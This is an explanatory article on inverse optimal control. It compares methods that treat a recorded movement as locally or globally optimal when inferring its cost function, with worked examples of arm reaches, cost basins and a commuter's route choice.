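# Local and global optimality assumptions about demonstrators in continuous inverse optimal control

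## Inferring a cost function from observed movement

Inverse optimal control is the problem of inferring, from recordings of a person, animal or robot moving, which cost function the movement keeps low. A cost function assigns each possible movement a number, lower for better movements, for example by adding up the energy spent and the jerkiness of the motion. Machine learning researchers study much the same problem as inverse reinforcement learning, usually in terms of reward, which is cost with the sign reversed. *The Inactivation Principle*, a study of human arm movements, traces the question to the control theorist Rudolf Kalman, who asked which quadratic cost a controller minimises when it steers a linear system along certain trajectories. *Inverse Optimal Control with Convex Features and Box Constraints* (2026) describes the problem as "now classical" in robotics and biomechanics, where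 researchers use motion-capture data to estimate the weights in a cost function for walking.

Roboticists want to infer the cost function so that a robot can plan a new path when its surroundings change. If it only replayed a recorded path, it would hit anything that had since moved into the way. Movement scientists want the cost function as a hypothesis about what the nervous system trades off. Both groups have to assume something about how good the recorded movement was, because the cost function they infer depends on whether they treat the movement as skilful or clumsy.

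### The forward problem and the inverse problem

Take an arm that reaches across a table to press a button, with a full cup standing in between. A simple model of the arm has two rigid segments, a shoulder joint and an elbow joint. At time step $t$ the state $x_t$ holds the two joint angles and their velocities, and the action $u_t$ holds the two joint torques. The dynamics, which the experimenter knows, give the next state:

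$$x_t = f(x_{t-1}, u_t)$$

Since $f$ involves no chance, the starting posture and the action sequence $u = (u_1, \dots, u_T)$ fix the whole movement, and the total cost is a function of $u$ alone. Most work in this field builds that cost from features, which are measured properties of the movement, and weights, which set how much each feature counts:

$$C(u) = \sum_k w_k \Phi_k(u), \qquad w_k \ge 0$$

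For the cup, one feature could be the squared torque summed over time, and another could be the squared distance between the hand and the button at the end of the movement. A third could be a penalty that is zero while the hand stays outside some margin around the cup and grows inside it. *Cost Function Estimation Using Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Minimal Observations* (Mehrdad, Meduri and Righetti, 2025) uses an obstacle feature of this kind. Studies of human reaching draw on a fairly settled set of candidate features. *Learning Human Reaching Optimality Principles from Minimal Observation Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Mehrdad, Sabbah and colleagues, 2025) lists seven, including mechanical energy, joint acceleration and the rate at which joint torque changes.

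The forward problem is to find the $u$ with the lowest $C(u)$ within the limits the joints impose. The inverse problem is usually to infer the weights from an optimal action sequence when the dynamics, constraints and features are known. *Inverse Optimal Control as an Errors-in-Variables Problem* (Rickenbach, Scampicchio and Zeilinger, 2023) uses this formulation.

In *Evidence for Composite Cost Functions in Arm Movement Planning*, for example, Berret, Chiovetto and colleagues (2011) asked twenty people to close their eyes and touch a vertical bar with a fingertip, twenty times from each of five starting postures. They did not tell participants where on the bar to aim. The cost functions that best reproduced the average movement combined the absolute work of the torques with the squared joint acceleration.

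When people reach for a point in the horizontal plane, costs on hand jerk, torque change and endpoint variance all predict nearly straight paths with a bell-shaped speed profile, so the data hardly distinguish them. When people reach for a bar instead, they can choose the endpoint, and the three costs predict different movements. Even so, the inverse problem has no unique answer in general. Setting every weight to zero makes all movements equally optimal, and multiplying every weight by the same positive number leaves the best movement unchanged. *Data-Driven Inverse Optimal Control for Continuous-Time Nonlinear Systems* (2025) uses the phrase "equivalent cost functions" for different costs that explain the same behaviour.

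Real data pose a worse difficulty. A person who reaches for the same bar from the same posture twenty times produces twenty slightly different trajectories. If the cost has a single best trajectory, at most one of the twenty can be exactly optimal. The feature list is also never quite right. Mehrdad and colleagues fitted weights for seven features to data from one of Berret's participants. The predicted joint angles were off by an average of 10.4 degrees with fixed weights, and 5.6 degrees when the weights could change over eight phases of the reach. Some of that error may come from the fitting procedure, but if a method required such recordings to be exactly optimal, the all-zero weights could easily be the only solution.

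### Probability instead of exact optimality

The standard way out is to suppose that good movements are likely, and bad ones possible but rare. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, gave this idea the form that most later work uses. Written with costs, it is

$$P(u) = \frac{e^{-C(u)}}{Z}, \qquad Z = \int e^{-C(\tilde u)}\, d\tilde u$$

The exponential form comes from maximizing entropy. Many probability distributions over movements have the same average feature values as the demonstrations, which are recorded trajectories. Ziebart and colleagues choose the one with the largest entropy, which adds no preference among movements beyond what matching those averages requires. Two movements of equal cost are then equally likely, and the ratio of any two movements' probabilities depends only on the difference in their costs. If the best way past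 the left of the cup costs 2 and the best way past the right costs 3, the left-hand movement is $e^{1} \approx 2.7$ times as likely as the right-hand one, and about 22,000 times as likely as a wild swing that costs 12.

To infer the weights, one looks for the values that make the demonstration most probable, which means maximising

$$\log P(u) = -C(u) - \log Z$$

The term $-C(u)$ on its own would push every weight to zero, since that makes the demonstration free. The partition function $Z$ pushes back. It adds up $e^{-C}$ over every movement the arm could have made, so it grows when the weights make everything cheap. The slope of the log-likelihood shows the balance:

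$$\frac{\partial \log P(u)}{\partial w_k} = \mathbb{E}[\Phi_k] - \Phi_k(u)$$

If the current weights predict movements that come closer to the cup, on average, than the demonstration did, the weight on cup avoidance should go up. The movements the person did not make affect the inference only through $Z$.

$Z$ is manageable to compute when the problem is discrete. Ziebart and colleagues studied 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh on a network of more than 300,000 road segments. They computed $Z$ with dynamic programming, which works through the network segment by segment without listing whole routes. In 53 percent of held-out trips, the predicted route covered at least 90 percent of the driver's actual distance, compared with 43 percent for a model that picked the fastest route.

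Computing $Z$ is much harder for the arm. A one-second reach in steps of 10 milliseconds has 100 steps and two torques per step, so $Z$ is an integral over 200 dimensions. Trying ten values for each torque would give $10^{200}$ action sequences. Dynamic programming avoids enumerating the sequences but needs a grid over the states. With 20 values per coordinate, the grid has 160,000 cells for a two-joint arm, which has four state coordinates, and 25.6 billion for a four-joint arm, which has eight. Levine and Koltun (2012), in *Continuous Inverse Optimal Control with Locally Optimal Examples*, tried the gridded version of the maximum entropy method on a simulated arm and found it intractable beyond two links.

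So continuous methods approximate $Z$. Some replace the integral with a sum over a modest number of sampled trajectories. A trajectory outside the sample may then be more probable under the fitted weights than the demonstration, and the fit will not account for it. Mehrdad and colleagues point out this risk for sampling in general. Levine and Koltun instead replaced the distribution with a Gaussian around the demonstration.

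### What the scale of the weights means

Multiplying all weights by a positive number $\beta$ does not change which movement is best, but it does change the probabilities, because $e^{-C}$ becomes $e^{-\beta C}$. Physicists call $\beta$ an inverse temperature. At $\beta = 1$, the odds of passing the cup on the left rather than the right were 2.7 to 1. Doubling the weights makes them 7.4 to 1, and multiplying by ten makes them 22,000 to 1. As $\beta$ approaches zero, all movements become equally likely.

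Scaling the weights also changes the spread around a single best movement. If the cost of missing the best value $u^*$ of some action is $\frac{w}{2}(u - u^*)^2$, the model predicts a bell curve with variance $1/w$, so doubling the weight halves the variance. The ratios of the fitted weights therefore describe what the demonstrator prefers, and their overall scale describes how consistently the demonstrator acts on those preferences. Someone with weights of 4 on cup avoidance and 2 on effort has the same preferences as someone with weights of 2 and 1, but acts on them more consistently. Comparing their raw weights without separating scale from ratio would wrongly suggest that the first person cares more about both.

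A demonstrator's consistency need not be fixed. Schach, Gottwald and Braun (2018), in *Quantifying Motor Task Performance by Bounded Rational Decision Theory*, had ten people reach for one of four overlapping targets under limits on reaction time, and endpoints generally became less precise when there was less time to plan. Their model uses the same $\beta$ as the plain maximum entropy model, and an infinite $\beta$ describes a perfectly rational actor. At $\beta = 0$, however, their actor falls back on prior habits, whereas the maximum entropy model makes every movement equally likely.

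Algorithms can get the scale wrong too. In simulated obstacle courses, Mehrdad and colleagues compared their own method with one that keeps sharpening the exponential as it runs, and found that the second method's weights grew much larger than the task required. Scaling all the weights equally would not have changed the planned path, but their ratios also drifted, and the weight on avoiding obstacles came to dominate the weight on reaching the goal. On the course with four obstacles, every path that started behind them got stuck in a local optimum and never reached the goal.

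### Local optima, global optima and basins

The cup example shows how that can happen. We can reduce the whole reach to one number $a$, the sideways distance between the hand and the middle of the cup as the hand passes it, negative on the left and positive on the right. Far to the left, the cost is high because the hand makes a long detour. As $a$ increases, the cost falls to a local minimum of 2 at $a = -8$ centimetres, rises to a peak at $a = 0$, where the hand knocks the cup over, falls to a second local minimum of 3 at $a = +8$ centimetres, and rises again.

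Both valley floors are local optima because no small change in $a$ lowers the cost. The left floor is also the global optimum, because no change of any size lowers the cost. The basin of a local optimum is the set of points from which steady downhill steps lead to it, so the ridge separates the two basins here. A planner that starts at $a = +3$ and improves its plan in small steps will settle at $+8$.

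The cost landscape can't be drawn when a movement is described by 200 torque values instead of one number, but the same definitions apply. A reach past the right of the cup is a local optimum if every small adjustment to the torques makes it worse, however much better the left-hand route may be. Comparing the reach with nearby movements doesn't reveal how good the left-hand route is. Finding that out requires evaluating movements farther away.

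### Why a demonstration can miss the global optimum

If passing the cup on the left at 8 centimetres is best for some person but the recording shows a different movement, there are several possible reasons, and they call for different treatment.

The person's movement may be only locally optimal. Perhaps the hand started on the right, or passing on the right is an old habit. The reach can be better than any slight variation of it, and practice that only refines it will not lead the person to a better path. Levine and Koltun give the example of a skilled driver who takes every turn perfectly along a poor route.

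Alternatively, the intention itself may vary. The person means to pass at 8 centimetres on one reach and at 11 on the next, perhaps to try something out or because the planning is noisy. *Practice reduces task relevant variance modulation and forms nominal trajectory* reports that Churchland and colleagues could account for at least 30 percent of the variability in behaviour by variability in the preparatory activity of the dorsal premotor cortex, a brain area active before a movement begins. *Posture dependent factors influence movement variability when reaching to nearby virtual objects* cites evidence that planning noise accumulates from one movement to the next, which could help people learn by making them explore.

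Execution noise arises after planning, as the person carries out the movement, so someone who means to pass at 8 centimetres might pass at 9. *The role of execution noise in movement variability* (2004) reports experiments in which planning noise could not explain the scatter of the reaches, while noise in the size and duration of the motor commands explained it well. The paper concludes that execution noise accounts for "at least a large proportion" of movement variability in general. That is compatible with Churchland's 30 percent, and the split between planning and execution noise probably depends on the task.

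Measurement noise affects the recording but not the movement itself. For example, the hand passes at 8 centimetres and the cameras record 8.1. A person can feel an execution error and correct it during the reach, but cannot do the same for a recording error. Measurement noise can still cause large errors in the estimated torques, because these are calculated from accelerations. Berret and colleagues tracked reflective markers at 100 frames a second. At that rate, a one-millimetre error in a single frame looks like an acceleration of 20 metres per second squared, about twice that of gravity. Like most laboratories, they therefore applied a low-pass filter first.

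A recording combines all of these sources of variation, and models often don't separate them. Rickenbach and colleagues write each demonstration as the optimal action sequence plus a single error term, which covers both an inexpert demonstrator and measurement noise. The maximum entropy model can account for this error only through the scale of the weights, so scatter from the muscles or the cameras makes the demonstrator appear less consistent. The opposite problem arises when a person always passes the cup on the right, within a few millimetres of the same path. So little scatter implies a large $\beta$, but at a large $\beta$ the right-hand route should almost never occur, because it costs 3 and the left-hand route costs 2. If the features allow it, the fit resolves this conflict by changing the ratios of the weights until the right-hand route has a low cost.

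## What a local approximation assumes about the demonstrator

Levine and Koltun's method avoids the conflict over the right-hand route because it never compares that route with the left-hand one. It scores a demonstration using only the slope and curvature of the cost at the demonstration itself. This makes the method fast and allows for a person who moves precisely along a poor route, but it requires assumptions that the full maximum entropy model does not.

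### Deriving the local likelihood

The obstacle is the partition function $Z$ in $P(u) = e^{-C(u)}/Z$, an integral over every movement $\tilde u$. Levine and Koltun replace the cost inside the integral with its second-order Taylor expansion around the demonstration. If $\delta = \tilde u - u$ is the difference between another movement and the demonstration, then

$$C(\tilde u) \approx C(u) + g^\top \delta + \tfrac{1}{2}\, \delta^\top H \delta$$

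The gradient $g$ contains the slope of the total cost with respect to each action value, so it has $d = 200$ entries for the one-second reach with two torques. The Hessian $H$ is the 200-by-200 matrix of second derivatives, which describes how those slopes change as the torques change.

The factor $e^{-C(u)}$ now appears in both the numerator and the denominator and cancels, leaving

$$P(u) \approx \left[ \int e^{-g^\top \delta - \frac{1}{2} \delta^\top H \delta}\, d\delta \right]^{-1}$$

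Completing the square shows that the exponent describes a bowl with its bottom at $\delta = -H^{-1} g$:

$$g^\top \delta + \tfrac{1}{2} \delta^\top H \delta = \tfrac{1}{2} (\delta + H^{-1} g)^\top H (\delta + H^{-1} g) - \tfrac{1}{2} g^\top H^{-1} g$$

The squared part is an ordinary Gaussian, which integrates to $(2\pi)^{d/2} \det(H)^{-1/2}$. The remaining term does not depend on $\delta$ and comes out in front of the integral. Taking logarithms gives the local likelihood:

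$$\log P(u) \approx -\tfrac{1}{2}\, g^\top H^{-1} g + \tfrac{1}{2} \log \det H - \tfrac{d}{2} \log 2\pi$$

Levine and Koltun write this in terms of reward, so some of their signs are reversed.

Statisticians call this kind of step a Laplace approximation. They normally expand around the peak of the distribution, where the gradient is zero, as in *A probabilistic diagnostic for Laplace approximations* (McDonald and Campbell, 2024). In the inverse problem, that would mean finding the best movement again for every trial set of weights. Levine and Koltun expand around the demonstration instead, so they don't have to solve the forward problem during fitting, but the accuracy of the approximation then depends on how far the demonstration is from the local cost minimum.

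When the cost is a weighted sum of features, $g$ and $H$ are weighted sums of the features' own gradients and Hessians, which the method has to compute only once per demonstration. The quadratic is used only to score the demonstration, and the fitted weights still define a cost for every movement, including movements far from any recording. Solving for $H^{-1} g$ directly takes time cubic in the length of the movement, but linearizing the dynamics around the demonstration reduces this to linear time. The printed equation for the Jacobian in the fast version has an indexing error, and Levine and Koltun's project page has the correction.

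### What the gradient and curvature terms measure

The quantity $\frac{1}{2} g^\top H^{-1} g$ is how much the demonstrator could still have reduced the cost by moving to the minimum of the local quadratic approximation. It is zero if the demonstration is already at that minimum. The gradient term therefore penalises weights under which the demonstrator could easily have done much better.

The curvature term, $\frac{1}{2} \log \det H$, is larger when the valley is steeper. In a steep valley, most nearby movements are much worse than the best one, so the model concentrates its probability close to the bottom. A set of weights therefore scores well if it puts the demonstration near the bottom of a steep valley.

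A one-dimensional example shows how the two terms determine the weights. A person reaches towards a button 10 centimetres away, and $u$ is the distance the hand travels. Effort costs $\frac{w_1}{2} u^2$ and missing the button costs $\frac{w_2}{2}(u - 10)^2$. The hand stops at 7.5 centimetres on one reach and 8.5 on another. The total cost has its minimum at $10 w_2 / (w_1 + w_2)$ and its curvature is $w_1 + w_2$. The likelihood is highest when the minimum equals the average of the two reaches, 8, and the curvature equals one over their variance, $1/0.25 = 4$. The first condition fixes the ratio of the weights and the second fixes their scale, which gives $w_1 = 0.8$ and $w_2 = 3.2$.

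With a single reach of exactly 8 centimetres, the method has no finite solution. Any weights with $w_2 = 4 w_1$ make the gradient zero, and the curvature term then grows without limit as both weights increase. Several demonstrations with some scatter prevent this, as does a penalty on large weights. With 200 torque values, even one demonstration is usually enough, because a few weights can rarely make all 200 slopes zero.

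### Keeping the curvature positive

The Gaussian integral is finite only if the cost curves upward in every direction around the demonstration, that is, if $H$ is positive definite. If the cost curves downward in some direction, the quadratic approximation falls without bound in that direction. This happens, for example, if the trial weights place the demonstration on a ridge in the cost between two routes.

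Levine and Koltun note that the logarithm is undefined when the determinant of $H$ is not positive. But a positive determinant is not sufficient. If the eigenvalues of $H$, which are the curvatures along its principal directions, are $-1$ and $-2$, the determinant is 2 and the formula returns a meaningless number. An implementation therefore has to check the sign of every eigenvalue.

The weights are guesses when fitting starts, so some demonstrations will probably not have a positive definite Hessian. Levine and Koltun therefore add a temporary regularising feature whose gradient is zero and whose Hessian is the identity matrix. A weight of $\theta$ on this feature adds $\theta$ to the curvature in every direction and leaves the gradient unchanged. They double $\theta$ until every demonstration has a positive definite Hessian. If the most negative curvature is $-3$, a starting value of 1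 goes to 2 and then to 4.

The feature doesn't describe the person, so $\theta$ has to return to zero before the fit ends. Levine and Koltun found that reducing $\theta$ too quickly makes the Hessian nearly singular and the computation unstable. They solve a sequence of problems with a penalty on $\theta$, and make the penalty ten times stronger whenever $\theta$ has not decreased.

Once $\theta$ is zero, the requirement still forces the final weights to place every demonstration where the cost curves upward. Levine and Koltun call local optimality "strictly less restrictive" than global optimality, which is true for exact optima, since every global optimum is also a local one, but not for noisy demonstrations. The full maximum entropy model gives a reach that strays onto the ridge a low but nonzero probability, while the local formula can't assign it a probability.

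### Three presuppositions and how to check them

The local likelihood assumes that the demonstration lies near a local optimum, that a single Gaussian covers all the relevant probability mass, and that deviations are small enough for the quadratic expansion to be accurate. An experimenter can at least partly check each assumption.

A local approximation assumes that the demonstration lies near a local optimum. To check this, one can run a local optimiser from the demonstration, using the fitted weights, and compare the reduction in cost with what would be typical under the model. For distributions of the maximum entropy form, *Fast PAC Global Optimization via Restarted Langevin* (Kontoyiannis and Meyn, 2026) shows that the excess cost of a random draw over the global minimum, measured in units of the noise, approaches half of a chi-square variable with $d$ degrees of freedom as the noise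 shrinks. The same calculation applies to a Gaussian in any single basin.

Half of a chi-square variable with $d$ degrees of freedom has mean $d/2$ and variance $d/2$. For a reach with 200 torque values, the excess cost under the model therefore has a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 10. A demonstration with an excess of 300 is much farther from the optimum than the model predicts.

The average excess over the training demonstrations is not a fair test, because a fit that can scale all weights freely makes this average, as estimated from $g$ and $H$, exactly $d/2$. In the button example, both reaches have an excess of $\frac{1}{2} \times 4 \times 0.25 = 0.5$, which is $d/2$ for $d = 1$. A better test uses demonstrations held out from the fit and checks each direction separately. Along a principal direction with curvature $\lambda$, the deviations should have a variance of about $1/\lambda$.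 Recordings of people are likely to fail this test in some directions, because a low-pass filter removes rapid changes in torque that the model may predict.

A local approximation assumes that one Gaussian holds the relevant probability. If a person passes the cup on the left in some recordings and on the right in others, a plot of the data will show two clusters. A single cluster supports this assumption less than it seems to, because the fitted cost may have other deep minima that the person never used. To find them, one can start the local optimiser from many movements, including some on the far side of each obstacle, and record the cost and Hessian at every minimum it reaches.

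A local planner that searches from a single start can miss much better routes. In *Maximum Entropy Differential Dynamic Programming*, Wang and Theodorou (2021) compared a standard local planner with one that keeps several candidate routes and samples among them. On a maze-like course for a simulated point mass, the standard planner ended with an average cost of 32.25 and the multi-route planner with 1.76. For a simulated robot arm reaching past obstacles, the average costs were 22.84 and 12.56, respectively.

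More starts do not guarantee success either. Kontoyiannis and Meyn tested their search on a ten-dimensional function with about $10^{18}$ local minima. Even with the best of their settings, the search missed the global minimum in 4 percent of trials and took an estimated 8.69 hours of computation per run. That function is a deliberately hard test, and the cost function for a reach probably has far fewer local minima, but no finite search can prove that it has found them all.

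Researchers disagree about how much this matters in practice. *Diversity in Action* (2020) uses Levine and Koltun's approximation for several interacting agents rather than representing the distribution by the recorded trajectories alone. *Energy-Based Continuous Inverse Optimal Control* (2019) calls the approximation's accuracy "questionable" for complex cost functions and instead draws sample trajectories with a noisy form of gradient descent. *Bayesian Inference for PDE-based Inverse Problems* (2025) uses a Laplace approximation for a different inverse problem but warns that any local Gaussian is likely to be inaccurate when the distribution has several modes.

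**The local approximation assumes that deviations are small enough for the quadratic expansion.** Suppose the left and right routes around the cup are equally good, and the cost of passing at $a$ centimetres from the middle of the cup is $10\left((a/8)^2 - 1\right)^2$. The minima are at $-8$ and $+8$, with a ridge of height 10 between them. Near the right-hand minimum, the curvature of 1.25 implies a standard deviation of about 0.9 centimetres. The table compares the true excess cost of several reaches with the estimate $\frac{1}{2} g^\top H^{-1} g$ that the local likelihood uses.

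| Hand passes at | True excess cost | Estimated excess cost | Curvature at that point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.6 cm | 1.94 | 1.68 | 2.08 |
| 8.0 cm | 0 | 0 | 1.25 |
| 7.2 cm | 0.36 | 0.41 | 0.89 |
| 6.4 cm | 1.30 | 1.80 | 0.58 |
| 5.6 cm | 2.60 | 5.42 | 0.29 |
| 4.8 cm | 4.10 | 36.9 | 0.05 |
| 4.0 cm | 5.63 | undefined | −0.16 |

Within about one standard deviation of the minimum, the estimate is good. At 5.6 centimetres it is twice the true value, and at 4.8 it is nine times too large. This happens because the cost flattens out towards the ridge, so the quadratic places its minimum far away. The typical reach has an excess cost of about 0.5, so one reach at 4.8 centimetres in a set of twenty would count for more than the other nineteen together, and the fitted weights would shift to accommodate it.

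One can check the quadratic approximation by drawing movements from the fitted Gaussian, computing their actual costs, and comparing these with the quadratic's predictions. McDonald and Campbell offer a more formal test. They evaluate the integrand at a small set of points around its peak, spaced according to the Hessian, and use the values to update a probability distribution over the integral. They reject the Laplace approximation if it falls outside the central 95 percent of that distribution. They calibrate the test to tolerate slight departures from a Gaussian, since hardly any realistic model is exactly Gaussian. They report that high dimensions remain a challenge for the test.

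*A unified theory of the high-dimensional Laplace approximation* (Katsevich and Spokoiny, 2025) bounds the approximation's error by the product of two numbers. One measures the third derivative of the cost, which a quadratic leaves out, and the other is an effective dimension between 1 and $d$. Roughly, the curvature has to be large compared with the square of the effective dimension for the error to be small. That square is 40,000 if all 200 torque values count in full, but 100 if only ten combinations of them matter. The theory is for an expansion around a unique global minimum, so it does not cover a Gaussian around a demonstration in another valley of the cost.

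### Splitting the likelihood by basin

The relation between the local likelihood and the full one becomes clear if we divide the partition function into basins. Every movement leads downhill to some local optimum, apart from those exactly on a ridge, which have no volume. So the integral over all movements is a sum of integrals over basins:

$$Z = \sum_k Z_k, \qquad Z_k = \int_{\text{basin } k} e^{-C(\tilde u)}\, d\tilde u$$

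Physical chemists use the same division to study how atoms arrange themselves. *The Dynamics of Structural Transitions in Sodium Chloride Clusters*, for example, computes the properties of small salt clusters by summing over the minima of their energy. For a demonstration in basin $j$, multiplying and dividing by $Z_j$ gives

$$\log P(u) = \underbrace{\log \frac{e^{-C(u)}}{Z_j}}_{\text{likelihood within the basin}} + \underbrace{\log \frac{Z_j}{Z}}_{\text{log of the basin probability}}$$

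This equation is exact. The likelihood within the basin measures how well the person followed the chosen route, and the basin probability is the model's probability that someone would choose that route. Levine and Koltun's formula approximates the likelihood within the basin and drops the basin probability, while a global method keeps both terms.

Applying the Laplace approximation at the bottom of each basin, where the cost is $C_k$ and the Hessian is $H_k$, gives the basin probabilities:

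$$p_k \approx \frac{e^{-C_k} \det(H_k)^{-1/2}}{\sum_m e^{-C_m} \det(H_m)^{-1/2}}$$

A basin is more probable if its best movement has a low cost and if the basin is wide, since a wide basin contains more movements that are nearly as good. *Starting from the amorphous ground state* (2023) uses this formula for the minima of a glass-forming material. So and colleagues weight candidate routes the same way when planning movements. *Superposition Enhanced Nested Sampling* (2014) points out that the approximation's accuracy depends on how close to quadratic the basins are and how many minima matter.

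The split also shows what the local method ignores when it adjusts the weights. Split by basin, the slope of the full log-likelihood is

$$\mathbb{E}[\Phi_k] - \Phi_k(u) = \big(\mathbb{E}[\Phi_k \mid \text{basin } j] - \Phi_k(u)\big) + \big(\mathbb{E}[\Phi_k] - \mathbb{E}[\Phi_k \mid \text{basin } j]\big)$$

The local method uses an approximation of the first bracket, which compares a reach past the right of the cup only with other reaches past the right. The second bracket compares right-hand reaches with all reaches, and this comparison pushes a global method towards weights that make the right-hand route attractive.

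If the person did choose the best route, ignoring how it compares with distant alternatives wastes information. Levine and Koltun acknowledge that their method makes no use of global optimality when the demonstration has it. For example, a penalty for approaching a cup might be zero outside some margin. If the hand passes well clear of the cup, the penalty's gradient and Hessian are both zero at the demonstration, so the local likelihood is the same whatever weight the penalty has. The full likelihood does depend on that weight, because if the straight path over the cup would save effort, the person's detour is evidence that hitting the cup carries a penalty.

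In *Probabilistic Prediction of Interactive Driving Behavior via Hierarchical Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Sun, Zhan and Tomizuka (2018) predict how drivers merge from a ramp, either in front of another car or behind it. They model the trajectory within each option separately from the choice between options. For the trajectories, they use Levine and Koltun's likelihood with different weights for each option, because a driver who merges behind may care more about comfort and less about speed. They then fit a second model for the choice, which includes the cost of the best trajectory under each option as a feature with its own weight. In the full maximum entropy model, by contrast, a single scale governs both how precisely a person follows a route and how reliably the person picks the lowest-cost one.

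### Two basins at two noise levels

A small calculation shows what follows from that single scale. Suppose the cost has two basins in one dimension, far enough apart to treat each as a Gaussian. Basin A has a minimum cost of 0 and a curvature of 4. Basin B has a minimum cost of 1 and a curvature of 1, so it is worse but twice as wide. Their weights are

$$\text{A: } e^{0} \times 4^{-1/2} = 0.5, \qquad \text{B: } e^{-1} \times 1^{-1/2} \approx 0.368$$

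and the probability of basin B is $0.368 / 0.868$, or about 42 percent. A demonstration in B is unremarkable under this model. Dropping the basin probability changes its log-likelihood by only 0.86.

Now multiply all costs by 10, which describes a person with the same preferences and a tenth of the variance. The minimum costs become 0 and 10, and the curvatures become 40 and 10:

$$\text{A: } e^{0} \times 40^{-1/2} \approx 0.158, \qquad \text{B: } e^{-10} \times 10^{-1/2} \approx 0.0000144$$

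The probability of basin B falls to about 0.009 percent, a log probability of $-9.3$. Both basins have narrowed by the same factor, so B is still twice as wide as A, but the cost difference in the exponent has grown from 1 to 10. The odds of B against A are $2 e^{-\beta}$ for any scale $\beta$.

The most probable basin need not contain the global optimum. By these odds, B is more probable than A when $\beta$ is below about 0.69, because its width outweighs its higher cost. This effect can be much larger in high dimensions. If B were 10 percent flatter than A in each of 200 directions, its width would multiply its odds by $0.9^{-100}$, or about 38,000, enough to cancel a cost difference of 10.5. Kontoyiannis and Meyn similarly warn that factors that vanish in the low-noise limit can matter a great deal as the dimension grows. *Transforming Design Spaces Using Pareto-Laplace Filters* (2024)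 gives the rule of thumb that, for basins of similar shape, the worse one starts to matter when the temperature, $1/\beta$, is about as large as the cost difference.

### Why precision makes the conflict worse

The quadratic expansion becomes more accurate as noise shrinks, because movements stay closer to a local minimum, where the cost is more nearly quadratic. *On the Convergence of the Laplace Approximation* (2019) proves, under mild conditions, that the approximation converges to the true distribution as the noise goes to zero. Katsevich and Spokoiny's error bound is inversely proportional to the square root of the cost scale, so multiplying all costs by 100 makes the bound about ten times smaller. For a precise demonstrator, the local method should estimate the likelihood within the basin around that minimum very well.

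Meanwhile, the full model puts more and more of its probability near the global optimum as the temperature falls. *Finite-Nudge Equilibrium Propagation in Thermal Ensembles* (2025), a paper on training neural networks, includes a general proof that the probability outside any neighbourhood of the global minima goes to zero as the temperature does. Kontoyiannis and Meyn show that this probability decays exponentially in the cost difference divided by the temperature. In the two-basin example, the log-probability of basin B drops to $-99.3$ at $\beta = 100$.

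The full model fits worst when the demonstrator moves precisely but in the worse basin. Suppose a person always moves in the worse basin, B, with a variance of 0.1, and the ratios of the weights are already correct, so only $\beta$ remains to be fitted. The local method infers $\beta = 10$, which matches the variance. In the full model, one $\beta$ has to account for both the small variance and the choice of basin B. The likelihood is highest at $\beta \approx 0.85$, where basin B has a probability of 46 percent and the predicted variance is about 1.2, twelve times the observed variance. A global method would make this person appear careless, with no firm preference between the two routes, although they take the same route in every recording and hardly deviate from it.

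## Demonstrators who settle for a local optimum

In that last calculation, only the scale of the weights could change. Usually their ratios can change too, so a method that assumes global optimality can also explain why someone keeps taking the worse route by inferring that the person dislikes whatever the better route has more of.

### A driver with a habit

Suppose two roads lead from a driver's home to work. Route A has length 10 and risk 2, and route B has length 14 and risk 1. The driver's true weights are 1 on length and 1 on risk, so the weighted total they want to minimize is 12 for A and 15 for B. The driver takes B anyway, because A was closed when they started the job and they never reconsidered.

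If a method assumes that the driver is exactly globally optimal, B can't cost more than A:

$$14 w_L + w_R \le 10 w_L + 2 w_R \quad\Longrightarrow\quad w_R \ge 4 w_L$$

So the method infers a risk weight at least four times the length weight, even though the true weights are equal. More recordings of the same commute don't help, since every trip along B gives the same inequality.

Adding recordings of other journeys can make the result worse. Suppose the same driver has no habitual route to the shops, and chooses a road of length 10 and risk 2 over one of length 12 and risk 1. That choice is right under the true weights (12 against 13), and it implies $w_R \le 2 w_L$. The only non-negative weights that satisfy both inequalities are then $w_L = w_R = 0$. Zhu, Zhang and Boedecker (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Convex Optimization*, warn that in discrete problems, constraints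 that require global optimality are likely to return a reward of zero everywhere if the demonstrator is only locally optimal. They use "locally optimal" in a slightly different sense, to mean optimal for the current subgoal, but the constraints conflict in the same way. They therefore fit a separate reward to each stretch of behaviour, and impose the constraints only on the states visited during that stretch.

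One can also loosen the inequality by assuming only that each demonstrator is within a known bound of optimal. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) works out which rewards remain possible under this assumption. If we knew that the cost of the driver's route was at most 3 above that of the best route, the condition would become $w_R \ge 4 w_L - 3$, which the true weights just satisfy. However, the bound has to come from a source other than the recordings.

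The maximum entropy model allows for mistakes, so it might seem safer. If the two basins are equally wide, the odds of B against A are $e^{C_A - C_B}$, and the cost difference is $w_R - 4 w_L$. Suppose the driver takes B on 90 percent of trips. Then

$$w_R - 4 w_L = \log 9 \approx 2.2$$

With the length weight held at 1, the estimated risk weight is about 6.2. Changing the scale doesn't correct the ratio of risk weight to length weight, which is 8.4 when the length weight is 0.5 and 4.2 when it is 10. Under the true weights, the model predicts B on only 4.7 percent of trips.

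A risk weight of 6.2 describes someone who would drive up to 6.2 units further to avoid one unit of risk. In another town, a car using the fitted weights might have to choose between a road of length 15 and risk 2 and a road of length 10 and risk 3. It would take the longer road, because the fitted weights give that road a cost of 27.4 and the shorter one a cost of 28.6. Under the driver's own weights, the longer road costs 17 and the shorter one 13.

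If the driver always takes B, the risk weight has no finite estimate, because the probability of B, $1/(1 + e^{4 - w_R})$, keeps rising towards 1 as the weight grows. At a weight of 10 it is 99.8 percent. Most software returns a finite estimate by penalising large weights, but that estimate depends heavily on the penalty's strength.

### What the driver's steering reveals

The driver also makes small decisions along the way. Let $s$ be how far they swing out around hazards. A wider swing makes the trip a little longer and a little safer:

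$$\text{length} = \ell + \tfrac{1}{2}s^2, \qquad \text{risk} = \rho + \tfrac{1}{2}(s - 2)^2$$

Route A has $\ell = 9.5$ and $\rho = 1.5$, and route B has $\ell = 13.5$ and $\rho = 0.5$. At $s = 1$, these values give the lengths and risks above. On either route, the cost is lowest at $s^* = 2 w_R / (w_L + w_R)$, where its curvature is $w_L + w_R$.

Suppose the driver's swings average 1 with a variance of 0.5. As in the button example, the average fixes the ratio of the weights at 1 and the variance fixes their sum at 2, so both weights are 1. Trips along the wrong road are enough to recover the driver's true preferences, because the driver still trades length against risk correctly on that road. If the risk weight had been 6.2 and the length weight 1, the best swing would have been 1.72.

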